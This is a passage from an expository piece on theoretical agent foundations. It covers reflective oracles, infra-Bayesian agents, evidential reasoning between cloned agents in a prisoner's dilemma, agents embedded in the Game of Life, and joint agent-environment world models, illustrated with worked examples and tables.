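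Reflective oracles provide lists like this. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Normally, an oracle can't answer every question about programs that use it, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?", where the program may use the oracle too. It avoids the contradiction because it may give either answer, at random, when the probability is exactly q.

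Consider a program that checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and outputs 0 if it is and 1 if it is not.

- If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would say yes, and the program would always output 0.
- If it were below 1/2, the oracle would say no, and the program would always output 1.
- If it is exactly 1/2, the oracle can say yes half the time, and the program then outputs 1 half the time, as required.

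Meulemans and colleagues recount that Fallenstein and co-authors proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. A version of AIXI with access to one can assign nonzero probability to environments that contain other agents of the same kind, which gives it a grain of truth. This solution is only theoretical, because no program can implement the oracle. Leike and co-authors showed that a program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually converge, but convergence doesn't guarantee that the program can compute how close its current guess is.

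Aryal and colleagues take a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, which doesn't require the true environment to be on the agent's list. The agent can leave some of its uncertainty unquantified and choose the policy with the best worst case. In one experiment, agents chose between two arms that gave rewards 70 and 30 per cent of the time, but in risky worlds the better arm sometimes carried a penalty of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret (its shortfall from the best policy) was 9.6, against 610 for a Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent were risky. When only 1 per cent were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs. Worst-case reasoning therefore protects an agent against a badly mistaken belief, but it can do much worse than Bayesian reasoning from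 correct beliefs.

### Beliefs about a universe that includes the agent

A reflective oracle lets an agent consider environments that contain other agents as capable as itself, but its own choices are still outside those environments. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after the agent's actions. A universe also gives the probabilities of those actions, so the agent has to predict its own behaviour as well as its observations and rewards.

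An agent with beliefs about environments updates them only when it sees the result of its action. An agent with beliefs about universes also updates when it acts, giving more weight to universes in which it was likely to act that way.

For example, suppose one of the clones assigns these probabilities to what she and the other will do:

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
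| She confesses | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If she treats the other prisoner's choice as part of a separate environment, the other prisoner stays silent with probability 0.5 whatever she does. She then expects 5.5 years for staying silent and 2.5 for confessing, so she confesses. But if she treats her own choice as evidence of what the other prisoner will do, the other prisoner stays silent with probability 0.8 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. Staying silent then gives her 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years on average, and confessing gives 0.8 × 5 = 4 years. If she reasons this way, she should stay silent as long as she thinks the chance that they act alike is more than 5/7.

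She can hold beliefs about universes without reasoning this way. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, she could instead follow causal decision theory and update only on what she observes, not on her own acts. They choose the evidential approach because it allows more cooperation and fits current AI models, which predict sequences of acts and observations together. These are reasons to study the approach, but they won't persuade a causal decision theorist that it is rational.

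Giving more weight to simpler universes is one reason to expect correlation between the clones. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since part of the description can serve for both, so an agent that favours simpler universes will expect some similarity between itself and others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this weighting always produces some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment, but the correlation may be too weak to make cooperation worthwhile.

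Modelling universes instead of environments doesn't provide a grain of truth either. Joint AIXI, an agent that Wyeth and Hutter also introduced in 2025, predicts its acts and observations together, but its behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles or with a similar device of their own. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the other agents' choices.

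These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. A clone who always stays silent in a repeated game will learn to predict what happens when she stays silent, but she won't test her belief about what the other clone would do if she confessed.

### An agent simulated by its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is part of its environment. One of the paper's example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so some finite patch of cells can run an agent. Some of these cells store the agent's internal state, and others serve as its inputs and outputs.

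Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the rest of the grid is a POMDP from the agent's point of view if, over some number of steps, the outside can affect the agent's internal state only through the input cells. So a POMDP can sometimes describe an agent made of the same parts as its world. The environment in this POMDP is always bigger than the agent and has infinitely many possible states. A POMDP also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's outputs, so it would leave out a neighbouring pattern that read the agent's internal cells and predicted its next move.

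### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of prediction that a record of an agent's acts and observations can support. An environment model predicts observations for any acts the agent might take. An agent model predicts acts for any observations the agent might receive. A joint model predicts the acts and observations that actually occur when the agent and environment interact. In each case, two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions, as in a predictive state representation.

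In one example, the environment has a hidden bit. The agent can reset the bit with a fair coin toss or hold it unchanged. After either action, it gets a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong. The agent repeats a fixed routine in which it resets the bit, holds it once, and holds it a second time if the reading after the first hold was 1.

Suppose the reading is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the agent kept holding and kept reading 1, the probability that the bit was 1 would rise from 0.9 to 0.988 to 0.9986 and so on. Each of these values gives a different prediction for the next reading, so the environment model needs infinitely many states. The agent model needs only three, one for each position in the rule. The joint model needs five:

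| Position in the rule | Chance that the bit is 1 | Next act | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to reset | irrelevant | reset | 0.50 |
| First hold, after reading 1 | 0.90 | hold | 0.82 |
| First hold, after reading 0 | 0.10 | hold | 0.18 |
| Second hold, after reading 1 twice | 0.988 | hold | 0.89 |
| Second hold, after reading 0 and then 1 | 0.50 | hold | 0.50 |

The joint model is small because the agent never holds more than twice in a row. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model always determines a restricted environment model, which covers only the acts that the agent might take at each point. In the example, the restricted model has the five states above and a sixth that means "no prediction". If the agent were to hold the bit when it was due to reset it, the restricted model would go to the sixth state and stay there.

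So a joint model alone doesn't determine what would follow from acts the agent never takes. For example, a second environment might differ from the first only in that holding the bit three times in a row destroys the sensor. The agent never does this, so the joint model is the same for both environments, but anyone thinking of changing the agent's rule would want to know which one it was in. Meulemans and colleagues face the same gap. Their agent works out an act's consequences by treating the act as evidence, which would mean dividing by zero if the agent were certain that it wouldn't take the act. They therefore require the agent to give every act a nonzero probability in every situation.

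The agent could also fill the gap by actually taking every act occasionally, but the joint model could then become much larger. If the agent in the example had even a tiny chance of departing from its rule at each step, holds of every length would sometimes occur, and the joint model would need infinitely many states too.

Even a joint model isn't enough when the environment predicts the agent's policy. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem two-boxes once in a thousand times, and the predictor knows that policy. The joint model will correctly show that two-boxing earns 10.99 on average, because the opaque box is almost always full. But an agent that always two-boxed would get 1.
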